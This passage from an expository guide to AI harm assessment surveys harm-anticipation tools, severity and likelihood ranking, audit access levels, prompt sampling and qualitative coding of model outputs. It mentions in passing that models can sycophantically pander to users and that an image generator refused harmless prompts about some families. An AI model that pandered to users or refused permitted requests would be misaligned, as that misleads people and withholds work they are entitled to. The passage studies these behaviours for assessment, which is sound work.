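They tried the method on five systems, which screened job applicants, assessed loans, diagnosed disease, removed toxic posts, and reported employees' toxic emails to their managers. Together, 98 crowd workers and GPT-3 produced 4,113 examples. The researchers removed 288 (7%) that they judged to be nonsense or not harms, leaving 3,825. Almost two thirds of the removed examples came from the crowd workers, even though the researchers had already flagged about 40% of the responses to each task and asked for replacements.

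GPT-3 wrote more than the crowd about poor service, lost opportunities and damage to wellbeing, and less about legal trouble, reputations and stereotypes. The difference was statistically significant for every system except the hiring software. Neither source was clearly more varied. For the email system, the crowd named an average of 13.7 distinct kinds of harm per stakeholder and GPT-3 named 14.1, but together they named 19.2. Some of that gain is automatic because a combined list can't be shorter than either of its parts, and the study didn't test whether more answers from a single source would have raised the total as much.

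The matrix's columns also affected the answers, which described more representational harm when the system missed toxic language and more allocative harm when it wrongly accused someone of using it. Whether the error happened once or repeatedly made no significant difference. The researchers suspect this was because of their wording, which in one case had changed little more than "a post" to "posts". Until someone tests wording that makes the repetition clearer, there's no reason to expect the matrix to bring out harms that build up slowly.

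All five systems were classifiers, which output a yes or a no. A generative model has no simple equivalent of a wrong yes, so an assessor would have to rewrite the columns. For an image generator that teachers use to make worksheets, the columns might be "stereotypes somebody", "gets a fact wrong", "refuses a harmless request" and "helps a user humiliate a real person". The last column, which covers malicious use, is easy to leave out. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that they designed AHA! for harm from a system's misbehaviour, not from malicious use or from a system that works as intended. Yet malicious use was the most common failure in the 499 incidents that Li and colleagues coded.

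### What nine professionals had missed

Buçinca and colleagues also showed the results to nine experts in responsible AI, seven from a large technology company and two from universities. Each first thought up harms unaided and then read the examples. All nine found sensible harms that they thought they would have missed. One had forgotten that software for removing toxic posts affects human moderators, whose job is already stressful. Another hadn't connected a refused loan with mental health, and a third was surprised that scanning emails could reduce employees' motivation. These accounts are specific enough to be convincing, even though people may be polite about a tool when its makers interview them.

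The interviewees also warned that someone would have to read thousands of examples to pick out those that matter, and that a hurried team could paste them into a form without thinking. The researchers therefore recommend that teams first anticipate harms themselves and use AHA! mainly as a check. One interviewee thought the large number of examples could be useful, because an executive who hears that a product has 700 legal issues might give the legal team a bigger budget.

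### Warnings while the developer works

Many people who now build products on language models are designers, lawyers or writers with no training in AI, and they may never see an assessment form. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) extends the AHA! approach to reach them in the software where they write their prompts.

Farsight is an add-on for tools such as Google AI Studio. As a developer writes a prompt for, say, a therapy chatbot, a symbol warns of possible risks. Clicking it opens a sidebar with news articles about related failures, along with possible uses and harms generated by a language model. Farsight finds the articles in the AI Incident Database by converting them and the prompt into lists of numbers, which are similar for texts with similar meanings, and picking the closest matches. Developers can also open a branching diagram of uses, the people each use affects,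 and the harms those people might suffer. They can edit the branches, add their own or generate more.

Ten developers took part in the design study and 42 in the evaluation. After using Farsight, they were better at identifying a prompt's potential harms on their own, and they found the tool more useful and usable than existing resources. They also thought more about end users and about harms that lead to other harms. Their improvement at identifying harms unaided partly answers the worry that such tools do people's thinking for them. But a developer can recognise a harm and release the product anyway, and Farsight doesn't help with prevention. Because its articles come from an incident database, developers get the clearest warnings about harms that have already been in the news.

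### Stories by people who will live with the product

In scenario writing, participants choose a situation themselves and write a short story about it, whereas the crowd workers in AHA! finished sentences that someone else had started. For *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) recruited 135 people in the United States through Prolific, a paid survey platform. Each participant read about what chatbots can and cannot do, then wrote a story with a setting, characters and a plot about the future impact of personal chatbots, using at least 1,000 characters of text. Afterwards they explained why that impact mattered to them.

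The researchers disabled pasting in the text box and ran the stories through a detector of machine-written text. They contacted 16 participants whose stories it had flagged, and 14 of them withdrew. The researchers also removed 15 stories that weren't about personal chatbots, which left 106.

The writers were fairly evenly divided about how chatbots would affect individuals, with benefits in 47 stories and harms in 40. They were gloomier about society, with harms in 26 stories and benefits in only five. Many of the harms to individuals were gradual, with characters losing their creativity, ceasing to think critically, coming to depend on a chatbot or drifting away from other people. One participant predicted that everyone would become "more dumb". Incident databases tend to miss such harms, so the stories are a useful complement.

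The study is weaker evidence that lay people notice harms that experts have missed. Most of its themes, such as unemployment, misinformation and privacy, are familiar from expert lists. Among the few exceptions, one writer imagined the birth rate falling as people withdrew into conversations with chatbots, and another imagined society abandoning religion. Neither fits neatly into the twelve categories of Solaiman and colleagues. A single story doesn't make either outcome likely, but an assessor could investigate both.

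Who writes the stories may affect which harms appear. Among White participants, 59% described something undesirable, compared with 44% of the others. The sample was small and the researchers call this analysis exploratory, so the difference is best treated as a reason to recruit a wide range of writers. Participants had also just read in the instructions that chatbots can be inaccurate, biased and bad for privacy, so stories about those problems may partly repeat what they had read.

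Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024), in *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI*, argue for the method on political grounds, because whoever runs an assessment decides which harms count, and a company may concentrate on those least disruptive to its business. They concede that stories cost money and produce no standard metrics, and they doubt that companies will adopt the method unless policymakers require it. Participants received $9.75 for about 45 minutes' work, so 135 stories cost a modest $1,300 or so before bonuses and fees, but reading and coding them properly takes much longer.

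### Scenarios for one chatbot in South Africa

Scenario writing becomes more concrete when participants know the setting of a particular product. The Mozilla Foundation describes a pair of two-hour online workshops on Zuzi, a chatbot that Kwanele South Africa is building to give legal information and social support to survivors of gender-based violence. Small groups developed their own stories and then pooled their observations. The foundation calls this approach "federated", after a technique for training AI in which many devices learn from their own data and share only what they have learned.

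In the first workshop, groups worked on five scenarios about a character named K, who wants to understand the law and find help. They wrote down what K would ask, what Zuzi might answer and which answers would help most. Then something unexpected happened in each story, and the groups discussed what could go wrong. In the second workshop, community members invented their own characters and tried the scenarios on Zuzi itself.

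Participants noted that a dropped internet connection, a nuisance for most chatbot users, may retraumatise a survivor who has to tell her story again. They also worried that Zuzi would answer the same legal question differently when somebody rephrased it, fail to understand slang or misspellings in languages other than English, or seem to promise emotional support that it couldn't provide. An expert working from a general taxonomy could easily have recorded only "unreliable in some languages". The foundation doesn't report how many people took part, and Kwanele's own staff led the discussions, so the workshops are better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often it would.

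### Language models as forecasters of harm

Letting a language model imagine all the harms would take much less work. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, tested this with models that are now outdated. They collected 91,930 news articles about AI from 266 outlets in 30 countries and found that 17,590 of them mentioned harms. From those articles they extracted descriptions of AI technologies, each paired with a harm that the article reported. They then asked four models to produce one harm for each of 514 descriptions. GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, worked from an instruction alone. The other two, GPT-3 and a basic version of Mistral-7B, had received extra training on about 32,000 of the remaining pairs.

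The researchers rated more than 90% of the harms each model named as very plausible, with GPT-4 scoring highest at 99%. Gaps appeared only when they sorted the harms into ten categories. Economic harms made up 10% of those in the news sample, but 25% of GPT-4's answers and 33% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's. Problems with governing AI made up 7% of the news sample, but less than 1% of GPT-4's answers and none of Mistral-7B-Instruct's. GPT-4 never mentioned the safety of self-driving cars and drones, or the difficulty of telling AI-generated content from real content. The two models with extra training covered all ten categories.

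The comparison favoured those two models because their training examples and the standard for judging them came from the same body of news. It also allowed only one answer per description, and a model limited to one harm will probably give an obvious one. GPT-4 might have filled some of the gaps if the researchers had let it name twenty harms per description.

No comparable test of newer models seems to have appeared. Models in late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, so little can be inferred about their omissions from GPT-4's. The procedure is still useful. An assessor who uses a model to list potential harms should sort the whole list into categories and look for empty ones, because a list can be one-sided even when every item on it is plausible.

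### Severity and likelihood in the human-rights approach

An assessor using any of these methods can find hundreds of harms and have only a few weeks to deal with them. The best-established way to decide which to address first is in the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles aren't legally binding in themselves, but companies in many industries use them.

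BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025) adapts the principles to generative AI. BSR is a nonprofit consultancy whose members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Its assessors define the scope, secure the cooperation of the teams involved, gather information and talk to people inside and outside the company. Then they go through the internationally recognised human rights one by one, asking how the product could affect each. They also trace how harm to one right can lead to harm to another. For example, a chatbot that reveals someone's personal details violates their privacy, and also endangers their safety if a stranger uses those details to find and attack them. Finally, the assessors rank the harms and decide what to do about them.

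Severity combines scale, scope and remediability. Scale is how serious the harm is for each person, and scope is how many people it affects. Remediability is how far anyone could restore those people to their earlier position, or an equivalent one. Money counts only as far as it can do that. If a sexual fake of a schoolgirl has spread online, compensation may help her family, but it won't remove the picture from circulation.

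BSR scores likelihood separately from severity, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 means a chance of up to 10%, 2 is 10–40%, 3 is 40–70%, 4 is 70–90% and 5 is more than 90%. It also uses five levels for each part of severity. BSR calls severity and likelihood together "salience", and warns that neither can always be quantified precisely.

According to *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (United Nations, 2012), a guide to the principles, severity must be the dominant factor in ranking harms, and low probability alone cannot justify giving a severe harm lower priority. Scale, scope or difficulty of repair can each make a harm severe on its own. Whether a company may legitimately delay addressing a harm depends largely on whether it could still be repaired later. The ranking sets only the order of work, and the company remains responsible for every harm on the list.

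Likelihood also becomes less informative as an assessment gets broader. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025), which covers everyone from data suppliers to users, found it less useful than it would be for a single product. Across a whole industry that could affect billions of people, somebody is certain to attempt misuse, and many harmful outputs have already occurred. BSR instead ranked the risks by severity and by their effects on vulnerable groups, including people who face discrimination in law or custom, poor people, and people who may need to stay hidden, such as undocumented migrants. People in hiding are unlikely to answer a survey, so an assessor has to look for them deliberately.

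### A worked example

Suppose a company plans to sell schools an image generator for making worksheets and posters, and an assessor is considering two harms. In harm A, the tool regularly draws scientists as men and nurses as women. In harm B, a pupil uploads a photograph of a classmate and generates a sexual image of her that the filters fail to block. The assessor thinks A is almost certain but fairly mild, and B is unlikely but devastating. The scores are invented for illustration.

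| | Harm A: stereotyped pictures | Harm B: sexual fake of a pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (1–5) | 5 | 1 |
| Severity (1–5) | 2 | 5 |
| Likelihood × severity | 10 | 5 |
| Place when ranked by the product | First | Second |
| Place when ranked by severity first | Second | First |

Multiplying the scores is common in risk management, but the result isn't expected harm, because the scores mark ordered levels and multiplication treats them as amounts. If we take the middle of BSR's bands, A has a 95% chance of happening and B has a 5% chance, so A is 19 times as likely, but its likelihood score is only five times as high. The severity scores are a bigger problem, because nobody has decided how much worse a 5 is than a 2.

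Suppose each step up the severity scale makes a harm *k* times as bad. B then has the greater expected harm if 0.05 × *k*⁵ is more than 0.95 × *k*², which means that *k*³ must be more than 19 and *k* more than about 2.7. If each step triples the harm, B comes first even for an assessor who cares only about expected harm. But a likelihood score of 1 also covers a chance of one in a thousand, and *k* would then have to be nearly 10 for B to come first, so the same two scores are compatible with either order.

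A's severity score is debatable too. If every school in the country bought the tool, the scope alone might justify a 4. BSR gives a similar example, in which one stereotyped image does little harm, but a tool that repeats the stereotype for years reaches many more people and may contribute to a rise in gender-based violence. If assessors record scale, scope and remediability separately, instead of only a single number for severity, critics can see how they judged each one and disagree.

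### Which rule to use

Weighing likelihood and severity together is reasonable when the harms are similar in kind, someone can correct them, and there is evidence of how often they happen. If the image generator sometimes misspells labels and sometimes gets dates wrong, the company should start with whichever error causes more trouble overall. Where it has estimates of how often each error happens and how much trouble each one causes, it should use them instead of multiplying scores from 1 to 5.

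Severity should come first when a harm is irreversible and falls on someone who never accepted the risk, as in harm B. A teacher can take down a stereotyped poster, but nobody can reliably recall a sexual image of a child once it has spread. Likelihood is also hard to estimate before release, particularly when it depends on people trying to defeat the safeguards. If one pupil finds a way past the filter and tells the whole school, a likelihood score of 1 may need to rise to 4 within days.

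Ranking harms by severity alone, however, would put an imagined catastrophe above harms that happen every day. Under the United Nations guide, assessors can treat probability as a primary factor for harms that haven't yet happened, but they can't postpone dealing with a severe harm simply because it is improbable. They can also require a plausible route from the product to the harm, such as the chain of events on a Risk Card, before giving any harm a 5.

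A sensible policy for the school tool would require a safeguard before launch against every grave, irreversible harm that could plausibly happen, and rank the other harms by likelihood and severity together. This needn't mean neglecting A. Blocking uploads of photographs might take a day, whereas reducing stereotypes could take months, so the company could do the first immediately and start on the second the same week. The ranking matters most if only one of them is finished by the launch date.

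The choice of rule also affects testing. *SHARP* (2026) criticises evaluations that rely on average scores, because rare worst cases do disproportionate damage in high-stakes settings. The school tool could produce one sexual image of a pupil among 9,999 harmless pictures and still have an excellent average score.

Every rule for ranking harms leaves open who supplies the scores. One professional interviewed by Buçinca and colleagues wanted AHA! to indicate how severe each harm was, while another asked whose values such scores would reflect. The researchers considered having crowd workers rate severity but urged caution about automating the decision. A company that scores its own product can choose scores that let it launch on schedule. For the school tool, pupils, parents and teachers could score the harms separately from the company, and the assessor could publish each group's scores. If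 the pupils give the stereotypes a 4 and the company gives them a 2, the company should have to explain why.

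## Reading the outputs of a model that cannot be opened

After the assessor of the school image generator has ranked the possible harms, someone has to find out whether they occur. An outsider usually does this by sending prompts and studying the outputs. How much the assessor can conclude from those outputs depends on what else the developer lets them see.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. Black-box access covers inputs and outputs only. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights, and lets the assessor train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.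 An assessor can have either of the last two kinds without the other.

| What the assessor has | What it makes possible | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Showing that a harm occurs, and estimating how often it follows the prompts tested | Causes, and behaviour on other prompts |
| Output probabilities | Reading off how likely a given next word is, without repeated sampling | Whether a whole story or conversation does harm |
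| Weights and internal activity | Checking what the model registers about a user, and bringing out behaviour that safety training suppressed | The developer's reasons, and the data behind the behaviour |
| Training data and documentation | Tracing a problem to particular material or decisions | How the finished model behaves |

Suppose a model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 90% of the time. An assessor who sees only the outputs must run the prompt many times to estimate that figure, but one who can see the output probabilities can read it directly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, expect this access to give more accurate estimates than sampling in tests for dangerous abilities. Output probabilities help less with a demeaning bedtime story, where the harm doesn't lie in any single word.

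Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of internal access with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. An assessor may worry that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. Outputs can only provide examples of the model treating both groups equally. If nobody could tell from the model's internal activity which kind of user it was answering, that would be stronger evidence that it won't pander to either.

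Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that training data alone is a poor guide to a model's behaviour, because the same data can yield models that differ in accuracy and fairness. They extend this point to the training procedure. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. Someone who saw the formula early might have questioned it, but they would have had to examine the feed to find out what effects it had.

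The names of the access levels aren't standard. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use "grey-box" for access to logs and system prompts (the standing instructions that users don't see) but not to the model's internals. An assessor should therefore list exactly what the developer provided. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders depend on the developer's discretion for access and often get only an API, an interface through which software can query the model.

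### Whether outputs are enough

Casper and colleagues make five objections to audits that rely on outputs alone:

- A model accepts so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and rare failures escape them.
- Auditors can't study parts of the system separately, such as a filter.
- The results depend on the auditor's choice of prompts, and a developer who knows the tests can correct those particular answers without fixing the flaw.
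- Explanations based on outputs are unreliable. A language model's account of its own answer often doesn't match how it reached that answer.
- The findings give engineers little help with repairs beyond further training on the bad examples.

The mathbabe blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), by a practising auditor, disputes all five. It argues that an audit establishes whether something is going wrong, and the people who fix the system can work out where and why. Auditors who also did the repairs would have a reason to look for fixable problems. The post also argues that a system's underlying reasoning doesn't matter if it consistently passes a good range of discrimination tests.

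This argument is persuasive about the separate parts, because a picture that demeans Deaf people does so whichever component is at fault. But the reply to the objection about guesswork doesn't apply to generative models. The blogger avoids inventing inputs by using all available historical records, which show how a system treated real people. Hiring software leaves such a record for every applicant, but an outsider testing a chatbot rarely has its users' conversations and so must invent the prompts.

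Cen and Alur take the middle position that every auditor should have at least black-box access and some will need more. They compare black-box auditing to crash-testing a car without being able to inspect each component. By testing outputs, an auditor can examine the system that people use, apply the same test to different models, and try situations that haven't yet arisen. Cen and Alur accept that outputs can't reveal a developer's intentions, which often matter in law. They go too far in calling the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice, since a developer can prepare for a known test.

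The two sides disagree mainly about what an audit is for. An auditor can prove that a system is able to produce a harmful output by finding one, but can't prove that it is unable to from any finite number of harmless outputs without further assumptions.

### Choosing prompts

A qualitative audit should begin with requests that ordinary users might make, because a teacher who asks for a story can receive a stereotype without attacking the model. *Teaching Parrots to See Red* (Shieh and Monroe-White, 2025) reviewed ten self-audits published by OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, which contained 23 evaluations of bias and discrimination. To varying extents, 17 of these evaluations assumed a hostile user, set out to provoke biased answers or started from material such as hate speech. The self-audits covered older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so practice may have improved since.

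Prompts should also leave unspecified the detail the assessor is studying. "Write a story of a star student who mentors a struggling student" gives no names, so the model has to supply them. In one output that Shieh and Monroe-White cite, John was the star and Maria, who had recently moved from Mexico, needed his help. The harm comes from repeatedly giving Latin American students the weaker role, so a tool that scores each story separately will miss it.

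Contrasting prompts change one detail and keep the rest the same. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models for bedtime stories for a daughter or a son. They also varied the storyteller (12 roles, such as mother or uncle) and the family's country of origin (35 countries). They requested five stories for every combination, 67,200 in all, and had 62,873 after removing refusals and failed attempts. Stories for sons used words about agency (the pursuit of goals) 8.5% more often than stories for daughters, and words about communion (warmth and relationships) 6.7% less often.

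### Repeating prompts and keeping records

Because models generate words partly at random, two outputs may differ by chance. For GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, the gap in agency words changed direction across the five rounds of stories. Sons' stories had about 2% fewer agency words than daughters' in one round and about 3% more in another. Each round contained up to 420 stories for each sex, so a single round would have been misleading even with a fairly large sample. The gap in communion words was more stable, with sons' stories having about 4% to 9% fewer in every round.

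Each repeat should start in a new conversation with any memory switched off, unless the assessor is studying how the system adapts to one user. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to preserve transcripts, times and the version of the API. An assessor should also record the exact model name, whether the test used the API or the public app, any system prompt, and settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words.

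The record should include refusals, because in a harm assessment a refusal may itself be a finding, particularly if the system refuses requests about one group more often than requests about another. Muthukumarana and colleagues had good reason to remove refusals from their analysis, because a refusal has no plot or characters to analyse.

### How many outputs to collect

Suppose a prompt leads to a harmful output with probability *p*. Then *n* independent outputs are all harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing the harm at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

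| Rate of harm | Chance of seeing it in 50 outputs | Chance of seeing it in 300 outputs | Outputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 39% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 2,995 |

For rare harms, the number in the last column is roughly 3 divided by the rate. Conversely, if an assessor finds no harm in *n* outputs, the rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 divided by *n*. After a hundred harmless answers, the rate could still be nearly 3%. At that rate, a product that handles a million similar requests a day would give almost 30,000 harmful answers.

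These figures apply only to the prompts tested, so it is usually better to spread the outputs over many prompts. If one everyday prompt in ten produces a harm 10% of the time and the others never do, the average rate is 1%. An assessor who picks one prompt at random and runs it 300 times has only a 10% chance of finding the harm. Running 30 prompts ten times each raises the chance to about 87%, and running 300 prompts once each raises it to 95%. With single runs, the assessor would learn that the harm exists but not which prompts reliably cause it. A sensible plan is to search broadly first and then repeat the worrying prompts, along with their contrasting versions.

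The formula also assumes that the reader will recognise the harm when it appears, and more outputs won't help someone who doesn't.

### From passages to themes

*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) shows what close reading can add. Dunlap and McCoy asked three models to speak as African Americans telling their life stories to an interviewer, and generated 1,000 interviews with each. Software then rated the emotional tone of every sentence from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive). The averages were 0.15, 0.16 and 0.26 for the models and 0.135 for text by real people, so on this measure the models' text was, if anything, slightly more positive.

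Dunlap and McCoy also read ten randomly chosen interviews from each model. They found absent fathers, gangs, poverty and the "wrong" side of town. The more hopeful stories were often about escaping through basketball or the army. The average tone scores had hidden this pattern because a sentence about loving basketball scores well for tone.

To do a thematic analysis of these interviews, a researcher would first read them all without labelling anything, and note what seemed odd or uncomfortable. On the next reading, the researcher would give each relevant passage a short label, or code, such as "father not around" or "sport as a way out". The codes would then be grouped into themes. A theme makes a claim about meaning, such as "Black neighbourhoods are places to escape from", rather than just naming a topic, such as "family".

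The next step is to look for passages that don't fit. Dunlap and McCoy report some, including pride in Black history and language and a wish to mentor younger people. These rule out the simple claim that the models portrayed Black people negatively. The narrower claim that the models kept returning to a script of hardship and overcoming it fits more of the evidence, including the repeated phrases they noticed across the stories.

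Thirty interviews can show that this script exists, but not that the words "African American" caused it, because life stories may dwell on hardship no matter who tells them. To test the cause, an assessor could run the same prompt with "white" or with no race given, shuffle the results, and code them with names and other clues to race removed where possible.

Finally, the analyst should state their standpoint so that readers can consider what the analyst was likely to notice or overlook. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026) reports that one researcher judged the quality of codes, and it gives her sex, age and training in qualitative methods and AI ethics. Readers would find it at least as useful to know whether an analyst belongs to the group depicted, speaks the dialect or takes money from the developer.

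### A shared codebook or a reflexive reading

Researchers disagree about whether two analysts should arrive at the same codes. Analysts who share a codebook should. The team agrees on a definition of each code, and at least two people apply it independently. *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a study of the AI tools that software developers want, gave each theme clear examples and near misses that didn't count. For "sport as a way out", a near miss might be a character who simply enjoys basketball.

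Reflexive thematic analysis, which the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed, treats the analyst's judgement as a resource. Codes change as the analyst's understanding grows, and two careful analysts may produce different but equally defensible themes, so scoring their agreement makes little sense. Readers of the analysis judge whether the quotations support the themes, whether the analyst has dealt with the counterexamples, and whether the interpretation explains more than a summary would.

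Researchers sometimes mislabel their method. Choudhuri and colleagues say they used reflexive thematic analysis, but they fixed the codebook before the main coding, allowed no new codes and calculated agreement scores. That is a reasonable way to sort thousands of short survey answers, but readers should judge it as codebook analysis.

In reflexive reading, a lone analyst may build a theme on a personal preoccupation. Two coders using a codebook can agree perfectly and still miss the same problems if they have similar backgrounds. Reflexive reading suits an early stage, when nobody knows what is wrong with the outputs. A codebook is better for comparing two versions of a model or counting how often a known problem occurs. An assessor who needs both can turn the themes from the first reading into a codebook and have other people apply it to new outputs.

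### Measuring agreement

Suppose two coders label 100 outputs as harmful or harmless. Each marks 30 as harmful, and they give the same label to 80.

| | Coder B: harmful | Coder B: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: harmful | 20 | 10 |
| Coder A: harmless | 10 | 60 |

Agreement of 80% sounds good, but some of it would have happened by chance. If both had labelled at random while keeping to their 30%, they would both have said "harmful" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and "harmless" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), for an expected agreement of 58%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the coders achieved:

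κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa of 0.52 is unimpressive because, as the table shows, the coders agreed on only half of the 40 outputs that at least one of them called harmful.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when harm is rare. If two coders each mark five of 100 outputs as harmful, with no overlap, they still agree on 90% of the outputs, but kappa is slightly below zero. A related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, can handle more than two coders and missing labels. Neither measures whether a team's definition of harm is any good, which is a question of construct validity.

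A low agreement score between coders is a reason to look at their disagreements before rewriting the codebook. The coders may have read a vague definition differently, or one may have recognised an insult that the other didn't know. Outvoting the coder who recognised the insult would raise the score but leave the insult out of the findings.

### Language models as coders

Reading thousands of outputs is slow, so researchers increasingly give some of the work to language models. How well the models do this work seems to depend on the task.

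Models are most consistent when they apply a fixed codebook to short texts. In the study of software developers, three models from different companies (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) coded the survey answers, and alpha ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across the themes. But alpha here measures only how well the models agreed with one another, and they could share the same errors. Two researchers spot-checked the results but did not report a comparable score for agreement with people. A review, *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026), cites one study in which newer models agreed better with human coders, and another in which accuracy fell as documents got longer.

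Judging whole stories appears to be harder. Muthukumarana and colleagues had three people compare 50 pairs of bedtime stories for qualities such as agency and warmth, then gave the same task to a model they call "GPT Astra-6", presumably OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The people agreed well with each other (alphas between 0.76 and 0.80 on the four qualities with enough data), but the model agreed poorly with their median scores (kappas between 0.18 and 0.36). The two statistics aren't strictly comparable, and other instructions might have helped the model. Its age is unlikely to explain the result, since it was apparently recent and powerful.

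Word counts also correlated with the reviewers' judgments at 0.67 for communion but only 0.25 for agency, which was too weak to distinguish from zero in so small a sample. The evidence that sons' stories contain more agency words is solid, but it's much less certain that readers would see the boys in these stories as more active.

Models are more promising as a source of ideas. In *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* (Moskalewicz, Sterna and colleagues, 2026), three models analysed interviews with 24 psychiatric patients, which human researchers had already analysed. Claude 4 Opus covered 58% of the researchers' themes, Gemini 2.5 Pro 42% and GPT-4o none. But each model proposed one theme that the original researchers had missed and judged insightful.

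Four experts then rated all the analyses out of five. The human analysis averaged 4.56 and Gemini's 4.21, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the two were equally good, because there were so few raters and two of them had written the human analysis. Longer analyses also tended to score higher, and the human one was three times as long as Gemini's.

*Going PLACES* (2026), a study of harmful images in the Global South, shows a workable way to divide the work between a language model and people. The researchers repeatedly asked the model for 20 new themes until they had about 60 for each region, and then two of them tagged each theme. For *StereoTales* (2026), researchers generated about 650,000 stories with 23 models and used statistics to find 1,580 associations between characters' attributes. People then rated how harmful the associations were. The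 researchers counted an association as harmful only if its median rating was at least 4, and they acknowledge that this misses some harms. It probably misses insults that only the group concerned would recognise.

Caution is also needed because a model may paraphrase where an analyst would interpret. For example, it may code a passage as "father worked away" without noticing that fathers are missing from nearly every story. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* uses this distinction as one of its tests of a good code. Models can also import other models' mistakes. Shieh and Monroe-White found that companies' self-audits often relied on automatic toxicity scores or on data that another company's model had labelled or written. Such tools have flagged people's accounts of suffering racism as racist.

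Human coders can also agree on a wrong answer, so *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) has experts check human and machine coding blind, without treating human consensus as the truth. An assessor can run a smaller check by reading a random sample from each category the coding model has used, including "harmless". If 1% of the outputs labelled harmless are actually harmful, a person who reads 300 of them has a 95% chance of catching at least one harmful output.

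### Filters, updates and causes

Even a careful reading of the outputs doesn't reveal everything. In *From Melting Pots to Misrepresentations*, Gautam, Venkit and Ghosh (2024) asked Imagen 2, a Google image generator, for "An upper class family" and got wealthy people who appeared white and Western. When they asked for a middle-class or working-class family, it returned only a message that the prompt violated Google's policies. It also refused to draw an upper-class Asian family.

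The researchers could show that the product left these families out, but they couldn't tell why. Filters might have blocked certain words or rejected the finished pictures. A filter can also make a product look safer than it is, because a system that refuses every request about a group will never produce a demeaning picture of it. Charnock and colleagues describe access that would help, such as letting evaluators switch filters off or see the system prompt. Without such access, an assessor can at least report refusals separately for each group.

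Developers can also change a model without announcing it, or send requests made under one model name to different models. Dehghantanha and Homayoun identify both as obstacles to reproducing a result, though they don't measure how often either happens. Alternating contrasting prompts is a simple precaution. If an assessor collected all the daughters' stories on Monday and all the sons' on Friday, an update on Wednesday could look like gender bias. Repeating some of Monday's prompts on Friday would help reveal the change.

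Causes inside the model are the hardest to establish, even with full access. Muthukumarana and colleagues could tell from the internal activity of one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, whether a story was for a daughter or a son. But when they replaced that activity with the activity from the opposite prompt, the words in the stories changed no more than they did after random alterations of the same size. They tested only a few places in one model, so the cause may lie elsewhere. An outsider's claim that the stereotypes come from the training data is a hypothesis.

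Contrasting prompts do support a more limited causal claim. The paired prompts differed only in the child's sex, so that difference explains why the average story changed. A developer can start work on the problem with that finding alone, then rerun the same prompts to check whether the fix worked.

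## Focus groups and workshops with the people a model depicts

In *AI's Regimes of Representation* (Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), participants from Pakistan discuss an image that DALL-E, an OpenAI image generator, produced for the prompt "Heer Ranjha". Heer and Ranjha are the doomed lovers of a folk tale from rural Punjab, and Ranjha comes from a farming family. The image leaves out Heer and shows a man dressed like a king, in clothes that are wrong for Ranjha's region and class. An analyst who didn't know the tale could have coded the image carefully without noticing these errors.

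One well-informed Pakistani could have pointed out this mistake in an interview. In a group, people also hear each other's reasons and discover the limits of their own knowledge. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop conversation in Pakistan about Nauroz, a spring festival. One participant described ten days of celebrations in Skardu, with contests to see whose egg would break. Another's community celebrated with music and sport, and a third had never heard of the festival in Lahore or Karachi. If they had judged alone, any of them might have rejected an accurate picture of someone else's Nauroz.

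Discussion can also reveal harms that don't appear in any of a model's outputs. *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* (2026) reports on seven focus groups in which 20 disabled people talked about generative AI in their everyday lives. The tools gave them more independence but also created new burdens, and many who distrusted the tools kept using them because they needed to.

### Focus groups in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan

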